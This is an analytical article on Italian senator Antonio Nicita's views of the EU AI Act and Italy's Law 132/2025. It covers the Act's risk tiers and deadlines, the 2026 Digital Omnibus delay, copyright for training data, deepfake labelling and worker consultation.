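# Antonio Nicita on the EU AI Act and its implementation in Italy

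## Nicita, the AI Act and the Italian AI law

Antonio Nicita is an Italian economist and a senator for the Democratic Party (PD), which is in opposition to Giorgia Meloni's government. From 2014 to 2020 he was a commissioner of AGCOM, Italy's independent communications regulator. His public statements on artificial intelligence concern the EU's AI Act and Italy's own AI law. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in Italy. The government proposed the Italian law, Law 132/2025, in 2024, and Nicita opposed it.

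Outside politics, he is professor of economic policy at LUMSA, a university in Rome and Palermo. Rutgers Business School's short biography, *Antonio Nicita*, also lists an associate professorship at Siena, a Fulbright visiting post at Yale and a period in 2006–07 as economic adviser to the Italian minister of communications. Nicita's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) adds membership of an OECD steering group on regulation and emerging technologies from 2015 to 2020. According to PwC's *Antonio Nicita*, he served from 2021 to 2022 on the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the European Commission's impact assessments, and has been a senator since September 2022. His expertise is in regulation, competition and media markets rather than computer science. Before he joined the AI debate, he had helped to run an independent regulator and had reviewed draft EU rules on the Board.

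### How the AI Act works

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so unlike a directive, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state, including Italy, without a national law to put it into effect. Member states still have to name the authorities that enforce the Act and set rules on penalties.

The Act covers public and private bodies inside and outside the EU, provided that the AI system is on the EU market or its use affects people in the EU, according to Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati's *Democrazia, innovazione e legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a briefing by the research staff of the two Italian chambers for a meeting of parliaments in Brussels. Military and defence systems and some research are exempt. Fines are a percentage of a company's worldwide annual turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher.

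The Act follows a risk-based approach, with stricter duties for riskier uses of AI and a ban on some. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The next covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for an employer, which may be sold only after meeting certain conditions. The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must assess and reduce the risks, train the system on good-quality data, keep logs so that results are traceable, and document how the system works. It must also give clear information to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), make human oversight possible, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness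 and cybersecurity.

Systems at the third level are subject only to disclosure rules. A chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a visible label. The Act adds no rules for the fourth level, which includes spam filters and most AI systems now in use in the EU.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk under the Act in two ways, and the date the rules take effect depends on which one applies. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on lifts and toys, and an AI system can also be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product covered by one of those laws.

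These rules grade uses of AI, but a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products, has no single use to grade. The Act therefore sets separate duties for providers of such models. They must meet transparency and copyright requirements and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. If a model is so capable or so widely used that it could pose what the Act calls systemic risks, its provider must also assess and reduce those risks. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission in July 2025, sets out ways to comply.

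The EU and its member states share supervision under the AI Act. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It can demand technical documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines. National authorities deal with most other matters. Each member state needs a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market and can order corrections or impose fines, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems. Italy gave the first role mainly to the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) and the second mainly to the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID).

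In 2026 the EU moved some supervision of AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives the Office sole supervision of an AI system when the same company or corporate group provides both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A chatbot that a company builds on its own model therefore generally falls to the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that an Italian firm builds on another company's model normally stays with the Italian authorities. The rule for systems and models from the same company or group has exceptions for product safety, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. If a national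 authority suspects a breach involving a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

### The calendar and the Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
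|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; duties on AI literacy (staff training) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name their authorities and adopt rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining rules; start of enforcement for general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and literacy |
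| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition of systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for older generative systems to mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new AI systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

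By December 2026, the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules on general-purpose models all apply. The high-risk duties, the most detailed part of the Act, do not yet apply, so the provider of the CV-sorting software has another year before they start.

It would already have to comply if the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 EU amendments that postponed and simplified parts of the AI Act, had not changed the deadlines. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 because the technical standards on how to comply were late and many member states had been slow to name their authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that under the proposal the high-risk duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed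 that standards or other tools were ready, or twelve months after for Annex I, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Their final text drops the floating start and makes the two latest dates fixed. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Colombo, 2026, *High-risk AI systems*), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III.

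Industry groups had broadly supported the proposal, according to Niestadt, and some had wanted an even longer delay. The Commission estimated that the proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the postponement. The EU's data protection authorities objected to ending companies' own duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and to ending registration for systems that a provider has itself judged not to be high-risk. The Commission had not carried out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

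The critics got part of what they wanted on these last two points. Registration is still required, in a simpler form. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. The lawmakers also added a ban on "nudification" apps and cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to four. However, they loosened the Act by moving machinery largely out of it and into a separate machinery safety law, and by extending several concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

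The postponement lets more high-risk systems enter the market under the old conditions, because a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Nicita gave his two Senate speeches on the Italian bill in March and September 2025, before the Commission had proposed any of this. At the time, most high-risk duties were still due to apply from August 2026.

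### From Bill 1146 to Law 132/2025

Meloni and her justice minister, Carlo Nordio, presented the government's AI bill, Bill 1146, to the Senate on 20 May 2024 (cover of the committee text, Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The AI Act was signed about three weeks later, on 13 June. The European Commission later objected to the draft bill, and two Senate committees spent months on it. Among other changes, they rewrote its definitions to match the EU regulation.

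The bill reached the floor on 19 March 2025. According to the verbatim record, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025), the rapporteurs Minasi and Rosa presented the bill on the committees' behalf as a national framework in line with the AI Act that would strengthen Italian competitiveness and keep AI under human supervision. Rosa called it a first stage and said it would put Italy a step ahead in Europe. The Senate approved the bill the next day.

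The Chamber of Deputies amended the bill on 25 June 2025. Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows the two chambers' versions side by side, and some of the changes are substantial. The Senate had required AI systems for public use, except those for military operations abroad, to run on servers in Italy. The Chamber deleted this requirement. It also removed the requirement that ethics committees approve the use of personal data in certain medical AI research. The duty to notify the Garante, Italy's independent data protection authority, remains, and the Garante can block the processing. The Chamber added a clause protecting democratic debate from unlawful interference.

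Both Italian chambers must approve the same text, so the bill went back to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September 2025. The EU deadline for naming national authorities had passed about six weeks earlier.

Law 132/2025 combines general principles, rules for particular sectors, public money and powers for the government. It states that it creates no duties for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Children under fourteen need a parent's consent to use AI. Doctors and public officials may use AI as support but must make the decisions themselves, and the law specifies where courts may use it. Patients have a right to know when their care involves AI, and lawyers, accountants and other professionals must tell clients that they use it. The law sets up an observatory on AI and work at the labour ministry and provides for a national AI strategy, which the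 government must renew at least every two years. It names AgID and ACN as the national authorities and leaves the Bank of Italy and two other financial regulators in charge of their sector. It allows up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technology and telecommunications. Copyright protects works that people make with the help of AI if they result from the author's own intellectual effort, and some crimes carry heavier penalties when the offender uses AI. Much of the detail remained open, and the law gave the government twelve months to adapt Italian law to the AI Act by legislative decree, a law that the government issues under powers and limits set by parliament.

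### The record of Nicita's views

The main evidence for Nicita's own views is his two floor speeches, of 19 March and 17 September 2025, supplemented by later press statements. He has also signed texts led by others. *Istituzione dell’Autorità nazionale per l’intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024) proposed a new national authority for AI and neurotechnologies, and Nicita is third among its 37 signatories, all senators. In March 2025 he co-signed amendments to Bill 1146, which appear in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale (1146-A)* (2025). In September he co-signed a motion, which appears in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale (1146-B)* (2025). A signature shows that he supported a text, but not that he wrote it or would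 defend every line. The speeches of party colleagues are weaker evidence still. Senator Camusso, also of the PD, spoke first in the general discussion on both days, but her arguments about workers and patients can be attributed to Nicita only where he repeats them.

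## His case for European rules on risk and on generative models

### Whether Europe is only the referee

Nicita made his clearest defence of European regulation in reply to another opposition senator, Marco Lombardo of the small centrist party Azione. Two years earlier Lombardo had read out a speech written by ChatGPT, a first in the Italian parliament according to the news agency Italpress. On 17 September 2025, in the debate before the final vote on the AI bill, he told the Senate that AI was a challenge to govern, by which he meant industrial policy, and not to regulate. According to the verbatim record, Senato della Repubblica's *342a seduta pubblica* (2025), he borrowed an image from a friend, the American technology-policy writer Alec Ross, in which the United States and China are the players in a global match and Europe is the referee, who by definition never wins.

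Lombardo contrasted China's €200 billion of investment with Italy's €1 billion, and complained that Italians discuss AI only as a danger. He said people who work in railway tunnels still learn by telephone that a train is coming. A health service that struggles to pay for treating chronic illness could use AI to predict patients' needs. Companies were waiting for the government's implementing decrees to find out whether they could use AI at all.

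This case can be made more strongly than Lombardo had time to make it. Rules give Europe some control over products, but the profits, the expertise and the choice of what to build stay with the companies that make them. If those companies are American or Chinese, Europe depends on them however good its rules are, and a provider that dislikes the rules can release its best model elsewhere first. Compliance also costs a small firm more, relative to its size, than a large one. Few Italian firms invest in AI. In the same debate, Camusso quoted figures from CNEL, the state's advisory council on the economy and labour, showing that only 4.7% of Italian firms with more than ten employees were investing in AI and 19.5% intended to do so in the next two years. People who support the AI Act can also find this worrying. Feleppa (2026), in *AI Act, Epifani*, interviewed the president of Italy's Digital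 Sustainability Foundation, who approves of the Act's safeguards on transparency and high-risk systems but sees the industrial gap with the US and China as the real problem.

Nicita told Lombardo that he agreed with his general approach but had always found Ross's line too simplistic. He said that a referee who proposes rules is first trying to decide which sport is being played, and it may be one in which whoever makes the rules can also take part. Six months earlier, in the speech recorded in Senato della Repubblica's *287a seduta pubblica* (2025), he had described the AI Act as only the part of AI policy that deals with risks and rules. He wanted industrial policy beside it, and listed the ten strategic sectors, from car-making to health care, that Mario Draghi had named in his work on European competitiveness.

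The claim that Europe helps to decide the game holds up fairly well. As Carlone (2025) notes in *L'Unione europea e l'intelligenza artificiale*, the AI Act is the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. American providers that sell in the EU must meet its conditions. Faini (2025), in *Umanesimo digitale e sovranità regolatoria*, calls the resulting model "regulatory sovereignty". It applies only in the European market, though, and works only if companies can follow the rules and authorities can enforce them. Nicita's case has weakened on this point since his speech, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, partly due to late technical standards.

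His suggestion that the rule-maker may also compete is weaker. Writing rules does not produce a European model developer, a data centre or trained staff, and Nicita did not explain how it would lead to them. He could have argued that a single EU regulation spares companies 27 national ones, or that customers are more willing to buy products they trust. Lombardo's complaint about the missing decrees would even have helped him, because a lack of rules also slows industry if firms hold back until they know what the law allows. But these arguments would only show that rules can help companies that already exist. Lombardo's point about how to get such companies stands, and Nicita did not dispute it.

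### Rules in proportion to risk

To explain why a useful technology needs rules, Nicita repeated a comparison he had heard the day before from a Professor Vicari at a presentation in the Senate. The combustion engine was a great innovation that changed everyone's life, but drivers must still be above a certain age, hold a licence and obey traffic rules, because the risks affect other people.

The comparison with driving licences is a good answer to anyone who thinks that rules and innovation exclude each other, since cars spread despite licences. It also fits the general idea of the AI Act's high-risk tier, where a product must meet conditions before it goes on sale, but it fits the details less well. Drivers take a test to get a licence, while most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, so they are closer to the safety approval of a new car model. An employer that uses CV-sorting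 software must assign competent people to oversee it, but nobody has to take a test. The harm can also be harder to notice than a car crash, since a rejected applicant may never learn that a program ranked her low.

The law requires a licence for a lorry but not for a bicycle, and the hard part of applying this comparison to AI is deciding which systems are high-risk. The Act does this mainly through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The high-risk duties do not apply if the provider of a listed system concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. Nicita has not said whether he finds the list too long or too short, or whether providers should make this judgement themselves.

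Three amendments that he co-signed in March 2025 suggest that he accepted the EU's approach as it stood. One would have made the Italian law take account of the level of risk to people's rights. Another would have tied the law's general principles to a system's risk, to whether it deals directly with people and, for models, to whether they are general-purpose. The third, which is the strongest evidence, concerned health care. The government's bill required AI systems in that field to undergo regular checks, and the amendment, as published by the Senate, would have limited this requirement to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The Senate rejected it.

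Nicita's other argument for regulation is about power. In March he called the relationship between freedom and power the "dilemma of dilemmas" of AI. He argued that a worker who negotiates alone with a company over the use of data about her work is in a weak position, so unions should negotiate too. He said consumers are equally alone if they cannot tell what AI has produced. He saw the same imbalance between countries, with digital giants deciding for everyone. In September he said that the bill dealt with matters of constitutional rank, because AI always involves a relationship with a human being. He also mentioned his complaint to AGCOM about a governing party's use of AI in propaganda, which he considered discriminatory and hateful.

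This argument explains the AI Act's choices better than the car analogy does. In the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, from recruitment to the courts, one side decides and the other has to live with the decision. Social scoring, which the Act bans, is an extreme case of this. But the argument also justifies going further than the Act does. A company can have great power over people through a system that no annex lists, and the Act's checks on product quality do little to change who bargains with whom. Collective bargaining, which Nicita wanted to add, belongs mostly to labour law.

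He also wants Italy to make more use of its data, and here his two aims can conflict. In March he distinguished "structured" data, which are subject to data protection law, from unstructured data about people's location, gaze, voice and preferences. He considered the unstructured data very valuable, for example for managing traffic or simulating how a disease spreads. EU data protection law does not make this distinction, and treats location and voice data as personal whenever they relate to an identifiable person. The AI Act treats similar data very differently depending on their use. It prohibits software that infers employees' emotions from their voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons, while a traffic model built on anonymous location data may carry hardly any duties. Nicita did not say which safeguards he wanted for the uses he proposed.

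### The withdrawn liability proposal

In his March speech, Nicita complained that the new European Commission had halted a planned law on civil liability for damage caused by AI, which he saw as a retreat. He blamed this partly on pressure from those who had started first in AI and wanted to keep their monopoly.

The proposal, which he called a regulation, was a directive that the Commission had put forward in September 2022 to help victims prove their case. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the company's fault caused what the system did, so the victim would not have had to reconstruct how the software worked.

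The Commission gave a different reason for dropping it. In its 2025 work programme, published in February 2025, it listed the proposal for withdrawal because it foresaw no agreement, and said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose another approach. Both accounts could be true, since lobbying can prevent an agreement. But Nicita named no company and offered no evidence, and the official reason does not confirm his explanation, so it remains a plausible suspicion.

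His regret at the loss is easier to defend than his account of the cause. New EU rules make manufacturers liable for defective products, including AI and other software, without proof of fault. The rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data. A job applicant wrongly rejected by CV-sorting software has suffered none of these harms and must rely on other law, such as anti-discrimination rules, where the main difficulty is often proving what the software did.

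### General-purpose models and the works they learn from

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are in two articles. Article 53 applies to providers of such models in general. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do. In addition, they must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Free and open-source models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on them.

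A 2019 EU directive allows developers to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of material), unless the rightholder has opted out. Article 53 requires providers to detect and respect these opt-outs as part of their copyright policy.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Models are presumed to pose such risk if their training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Neither of Nicita's two speeches covers these duties or the code of practice, and no statement by him on the Digital Omnibus has been found.

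Nicita has spoken about the material that models learn from. On 17 September 2025 he spoke in favour of motion G3.100, which Senator Basso of the PD had drafted as first signatory and Nicita had co-signed. The signatories asked the government to consider requiring a full public account of the protected works used in training, and to protect actors, dubbing artists, illustrators and other creative workers against unfair contract terms. Nicita described the motion as a "double protection", under which models may learn from information but its owners are paid, although the text printed by the Senate contains no request for payment. He also said that actors and others whose image has economic value need a right over their digital selves. The Senate rejected the motion.

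An amendment from March 2025 is better evidence of his own thinking, because he was its first signatory. It would have let developers train generative models on protected works without the owners' consent, for research, technological development and innovation, provided that the copies did not compete commercially with the originals. If a new product then went on sale, its maker would have had to

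- add a watermark showing which works had contributed and how much they mattered to the product's value;
- notify the owners once a year and make them a fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory offer of payment.

Developers would also have kept a detailed register of the works they used. AGCOM would have set the watermark standards, the method for calculating prices and the smallest contribution that deserved payment. It could also have authorised exemptions for projects purely in the public interest, such as public health. In a fifteen-second presentation to the Senate, Nicita compared the idea to Japan's copyright exemption and said that the government's undersecretary shared the approach. The undersecretary nonetheless advised against the amendment, and the Senate voted it down.

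The AI Act meets only some of these requests:

| Request | How Nicita supported it | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Public account of the works used in training | Co-signed motion | Partly: a public summary, but no list of every work |
| Register of works, open to the regulator | His own amendment | Partly: technical documentation for the AI Office, including where the data came from |
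| Payment to rightholders | His speech and his own amendment | No: providers must respect opt-outs, but the Act creates no right to payment |
| Watermark that identifies the source works | His own amendment | No: its marking rules show that AI produced the content, not which works it drew on |
| Protection against unfair contracts for artists | Co-signed motion | No |

The gap is narrower on transparency than on payment. Under the Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary, developers are to list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. A newspaper can probably find itself in that summary, but a novelist may not be able to. The motion's list of works would help the novelist more, but it would cost the developer much more.

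Payment by contribution is difficult in practice because a watermark can show where a file came from but cannot by itself measure how much one novel contributed to a model trained on millions of texts, or to one of that model's answers. In September Nicita described tracing these contributions as a field of active research, but his amendment six months earlier would have made it a legal duty and left AGCOM to work out the method.

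Nicita's amendment would also have replaced authors' right under the 2019 directive to refuse the use of their work with a claim to later payment. For commercial developers, this would probably have conflicted with EU law, which leaves member states little room to create new copyright exceptions. Senator Di Girolamo of the Five Star Movement instead proposed requiring consent before training and payment in proportion to revenue, but she also asked to add her name to Nicita's amendment. Nicita cited Japan's exemption as a model, but his version was considerably stricter, because Japan's imposes no general duty to pay.

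The reason he gave for wanting an exemption was the Italian language. In September he said that Italy risks losing a store of knowledge if developers build every generative model on a foreign language, a danger that Japan and India had recently recognised. In March he had warned against leaving AI language generation to others abroad. The AI Act does little to address this concern, as it sets no minimum share of Italian, or of any other language, in the training of a general-purpose model. The closest rule concerns high-risk systems, whose training data must suit the place and setting in which people will use them.

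An exemption would have made Italian books and newspapers easier to use, but it would not have required anyone to use them. The duty to trace and pay for each work gives developers a reason not to, since they could avoid the expense by training on cheaper English text. Publicly funded models might avoid this expense under the amendment's exception for public-interest projects, but the examples it gives are health, the environment and national security, and it does not mention language.

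## Does the Italian law duplicate, contradict or carry out the AI Act?

Nicita's main complaint about the Italian bill was that it did too little. In his speech of 19 March 2025, he argued that the AI Act covered only risks and rules, so national law should add to it. He wanted Italy to experiment and "do a bit of gold plating", going further than the EU in ways that other countries and the EU itself might later copy. He also wanted it to support industry, research and skills, and to fund those policies.

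Gold plating means adding national requirements to those in an EU law. The term is usually a criticism, because extra national rules raise companies' costs and make it harder to sell the same product across the EU, but Nicita meant it as praise. He described it as the kind of experimentation that the AI Act provides for. However, the Act provides for experimentation through regulatory sandboxes, where new systems are tested, and gives member states much less freedom to add duties.

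### Four views of the bill

The bill's supporters disagreed about whether it went beyond the Act. Rosa, one of the rapporteurs, said it was in "complete harmony" with the EU regulation. Senator Ronzulli of Forza Italia, a governing party, said in the same debate that it amplified the European rules and made them more ambitious, which is close to what Nicita wanted. The Senate passed the final text in September by 77 votes to 55, with two abstentions. Alfieri reported in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali* (2025) that Alessio Butti, the government's undersecretary for innovation, then called the law complementary to the AI Act. Butti argued that the Act regulates technical procedures and risk assessment but does not cover ethics in detail, and that the Italian law also deals with defence and security, which are outside the EU's powers.

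Butti's description fits the law's rules for particular sectors, such as a patient's right to know that AI is involved in her care, better than it fits the law's general principles. In *Commento all'art. 1*, Burelli (2026), a scholar of EU law at the University of Milan, finds that the aims in Article 1 of the Italian law, such as human-centred AI and the protection of fundamental rights, repeat those of the Act. The law mostly exempts defence and security bodies rather than regulating their use of AI.

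Senator Musolino of Italia Viva, a small opposition party, made nearly the opposite complaint to Nicita's. She said the government had failed to keep its promise not to overlap with the AI Act, since the European Commission had found that the bill repeated the Act in some places and went beyond it in others. She also objected that parliament would lose control as the rules passed from an EU regulation to a national law and then to government decrees.

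Nicita's party colleagues in the Chamber of Deputies took a third position. Their dossier *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Deputati PD, 2025) welcomed a PD amendment under which the law creates no duties beyond those in the AI Act. The deputies called this principle indispensable to avoid burdening development. They voted against the law for other reasons, including its lack of funding and worker protections. No statement by Nicita on this clause has been found.

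A ban on extra duties is hard to reconcile with gold plating, yet Nicita has supported both. In July 2025 he co-signed an amendment on the government's power to regulate the data and algorithms used to train AI, which would have held the government to an Italian rule against stricter measures or heavier compliance costs than the EU minimum. According to the list of amendments published by the Senato della Repubblica, he also co-signed a proposal that week to make digital platforms obtain users' consent before training AI on their content. EU data protection law does not always require consent for this, so the proposal went beyond the minimum. The committees ruled both amendments inadmissible.

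The two positions could be reconciled if Parliament openly chose a few additions and forbade the government to add others by decree. That would be sensible, but Nicita has not proposed it, and the clause his colleagues welcomed does not distinguish between additions by Parliament and additions by decree.

### What the Commission challenged

Under a 2015 EU directive, a government that drafts technical rules for products or online services must notify the Commission and wait at least three months before adopting them. Italy notified its AI bill, and the Commission replied with a "detailed opinion", a formal warning that a draft may conflict with EU law. *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* (Burelli, 2025) dates the opinion to 4 November 2024, while the law firm Hogan Lovells gives 5 November. The opinion challenged two articles, and it also raised the issue of the supervisors' independence,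 according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*.

One was Article 23, on labelling. Anyone who distributed content that AI had made or even partly altered would have had to say so at the beginning and end, and video platforms would have had to let users flag such content. Burelli explains that Article 50 of the AI Act already regulates the marking of AI content. The Italian duty to label was stricter, so it added obligations the Act does not contain. She considers the rule for platforms a problem even if it added nothing, because copying an EU rule into national law interferes with its direct and uniform application.

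The other was Article 5(1)(d), which directed public bodies to favour AI suppliers that keep critical data in Italian data centres. This puts data centres in other EU countries at a disadvantage and so may restrict free movement within the single market.

In response, the Senate committees removed the labelling article, but the preference for Italian data centres remained. The Chamber later deleted the stricter duty to keep public AI systems on servers in Italy. Alfieri reports that it did so to avoid a conflict with the free movement of data.

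In March Nicita co-signed an amendment extending the preference to data centres anywhere in the EU, and Burelli mentions this wording as a way to solve the problem. But he and Basso also proposed that public AI systems handling "strategic data" must run on servers in Italy, and they proposed this again in July, after the Chamber had deleted the general duty. A rule limited to strategic data is easier to defend because national security remains a matter for member states, but the amendment did not define strategic data, so it could have covered a great deal.

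Musolino's claim that the bill conflicted with the AI Act was therefore partly out of date when she made it, because the labelling article had already been removed. She had a stronger case when she complained that the bill restricted judges' use of AI more than the EU does, and Burelli agrees. The Act treats AI for the courts as high-risk only when it helps to establish facts or to interpret and apply the law, and even then the Act allows it under certain conditions.

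### How much a country may add

According to the AI Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. Burelli thinks the question is still partly open. She writes that the choice of a regulation suggests full harmonisation, but that the Act leaves so many decisions to the member states that it is neither a strict maximum standard nor only a minimum one.

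In her 2026 commentary she adds the general test from a 2018 judgment of the EU Court of Justice. A state may adopt measures to carry out a regulation if they do not obstruct its direct application, do not hide that it is EU law, and stay within the discretion it gives. Even accurate copying can fail this test. In 1973 the Court found that Italy had caused confusion by reproducing EU regulations in its own law, because people could no longer tell what kind of rules these were or when they took effect. Someone who thinks that a right comes from an Italian law may not know that they can invoke the EU regulation against a conflicting Italian law.

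As a safeguard against conflict, Article 1(2) of *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), the official text of Law 132/2025, requires the law's provisions to be read and applied in line with the AI Act. The government's draft had referred only to EU law in general. The clause helps where the Italian wording is ambiguous, but a court would still have to disregard a rule that plainly adds a forbidden duty.

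The clause against extra duties is harder to interpret. It concerns duties "for" AI systems and general-purpose models, yet the same law requires lawyers who use AI to tell their clients, and requires parental consent before young children use it. The government can reply that these duties fall on people, not systems. If that is right, the clause bans less than the PD deputies supposed, and it would also have left room for some of Nicita's additions.

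The Italian law carries out the AI Act where it names authorities and gives the government power to adapt Italian law. Its general principles mostly duplicate the Act, and the remaining risk of conflict comes from the data-centre preference and some of the sector rules. On most points, however, the law neither copies the Act outright nor conflicts with it.

### A fake video of a politician

Nicita has sought a compulsory mark on AI content for longer than any other addition. On 9 November 2023, PD senators presented a bill called the Digital Innovation Act and showed a fake video of Giorgia Meloni they had made with AI. Nicita and Basso recalled this in a joint statement of 10 June 2026, which appears in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Pd, Meloni chiede oggi cio' che la sua maggioranza boccia dal 2023*. They had proposed a clear and visible "AI Made" mark for artificially generated videos, images,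 voices and texts.

At the time, the EU's lawmakers had not yet agreed on the AI Act, so the mark would have filled a gap. Article 50 has since begun to apply. If a party published a similar video today, the provider of the video generator would have to put a machine-readable mark in the file so that software could detect it. The party, as deployer, would have to tell viewers clearly that the video was artificial, no later than when they first saw it. If the video was obvious satire, the party would still have to tell them, but could do so in a way that did not spoil the joke.

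A general mark would add obligations such as those in Amendment 3.8, which Nicita co-signed in July 2025. The amendment would have required everyone responsible for publishing AI content, in any medium, to label it at the beginning and end, even if AI had made only part of it.

| Content | Article 50 | Amendment 3.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake video of a politician, published by a party | Machine-readable mark and visible disclosure | Watermark and label at beginning and end |
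| The same video as obvious satire | Machine-readable mark and lighter disclosure | The same label, with no exception |
| AI-written news article that an editor has checked and takes responsibility for | Machine-readable mark only | Watermark and label |
| AI drawing that nobody would mistake for a photograph | Machine-readable mark only | Watermark and label |

The amendment would have changed least in the case the senators used to promote their idea. It would mostly have affected harmless content. As AI tools become part of ordinary editing, a label for anything made "in part" with AI would appear almost everywhere and tell viewers little. It would also not stop fraudsters, who have no reason to label their fakes. Law 132/2025 deals with such fakes by making it a crime to spread AI fakes that cause harm, punishable by one to five years in prison.

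In March 2025 Nicita had been the first signatory of a better-targeted version. It covered only information that AI had made or altered so that false things looked true. Such content would have carried the letters "IA" (the Italian for AI), or an announcement for audio. Creative, satirical and artistic works would have been exempt. AGCOM would have designed the mark and set rules for monitoring, removal and penalties. In his speech that month Nicita presented labelling as a way to carry out the AI Act. This version comes close to that, but its exemption for satire could not have cancelled the EU duty to disclose a deepfake.

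The best legal argument for a national mark is Article 50(6), which leaves in place other transparency duties that national law sets for deployers. It might protect a duty on the party that makes the video, but it gives less support to a duty on a broadcaster or website that only distributes it. The Commission objected to the government's labels despite this provision.

That objection also complicates Nicita and Basso's accusation, in their June 2026 statement, that Meloni was now asking for what her majority had refused since 2023. Her government's original bill required labels at the beginning and end of AI content, and the Senate committees dropped the requirement after the Commission's opinion. Amendment 3.8 would have restored much the same duty, but the committees ruled it inadmissible rather than voting it down. This was probably because, when a bill returns from the Chamber, the Senate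 may change little more than what the Chamber altered. By June 2026, Article 50 was less than eight weeks from taking effect.

### Unions and AI at work

The AI Act expressly permits what Nicita calls gold plating in worker protection. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI, and to encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same.

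The amendments that Nicita co-signed in March 2025, as published by the Senato della Repubblica, fit this permission well. One required employers to consult the main national unions before using AI at work. Others would have

- made employers inform unions as well as individual workers;
- banned AI from discriminating against union members;
- given unions and employers' associations seats on the new observatory on AI and work.

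Camusso, who argued for such amendments in the debate, gave the example of a hiring system that learns from past data that union members are undesirable and then rejects them. She said the majority had turned down all the union amendments in committee and had answered that existing law was enough.

That answer is partly right. Italian employers must already inform workers and their union representatives about fully automated decision-making and monitoring systems. From December 2027, the AI Act will add a similar duty to inform workers' representatives about high-risk systems. But telling a union about a CV-sorting program is different from discussing the program with the union before the company buys it. Many systems are also neither fully automated nor high-risk. The CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, called the final law a missed opportunity because it mostly repeated existing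 duties to inform.

Nicita described the aim as putting unions at the centre of negotiation, but the consultation amendment required only a discussion, not an agreement, so a company could have listened to the unions and then gone ahead. It also covered every use of AI at work and named national unions rather than workplace representatives. A small firm would have had to consult national unions before using a program to translate its emails. Nicita's case for stronger protection is sound under EU law, but this text fitted poorly with the risk-based approach he supports elsewhere.

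### One billion euros and digital sovereignty

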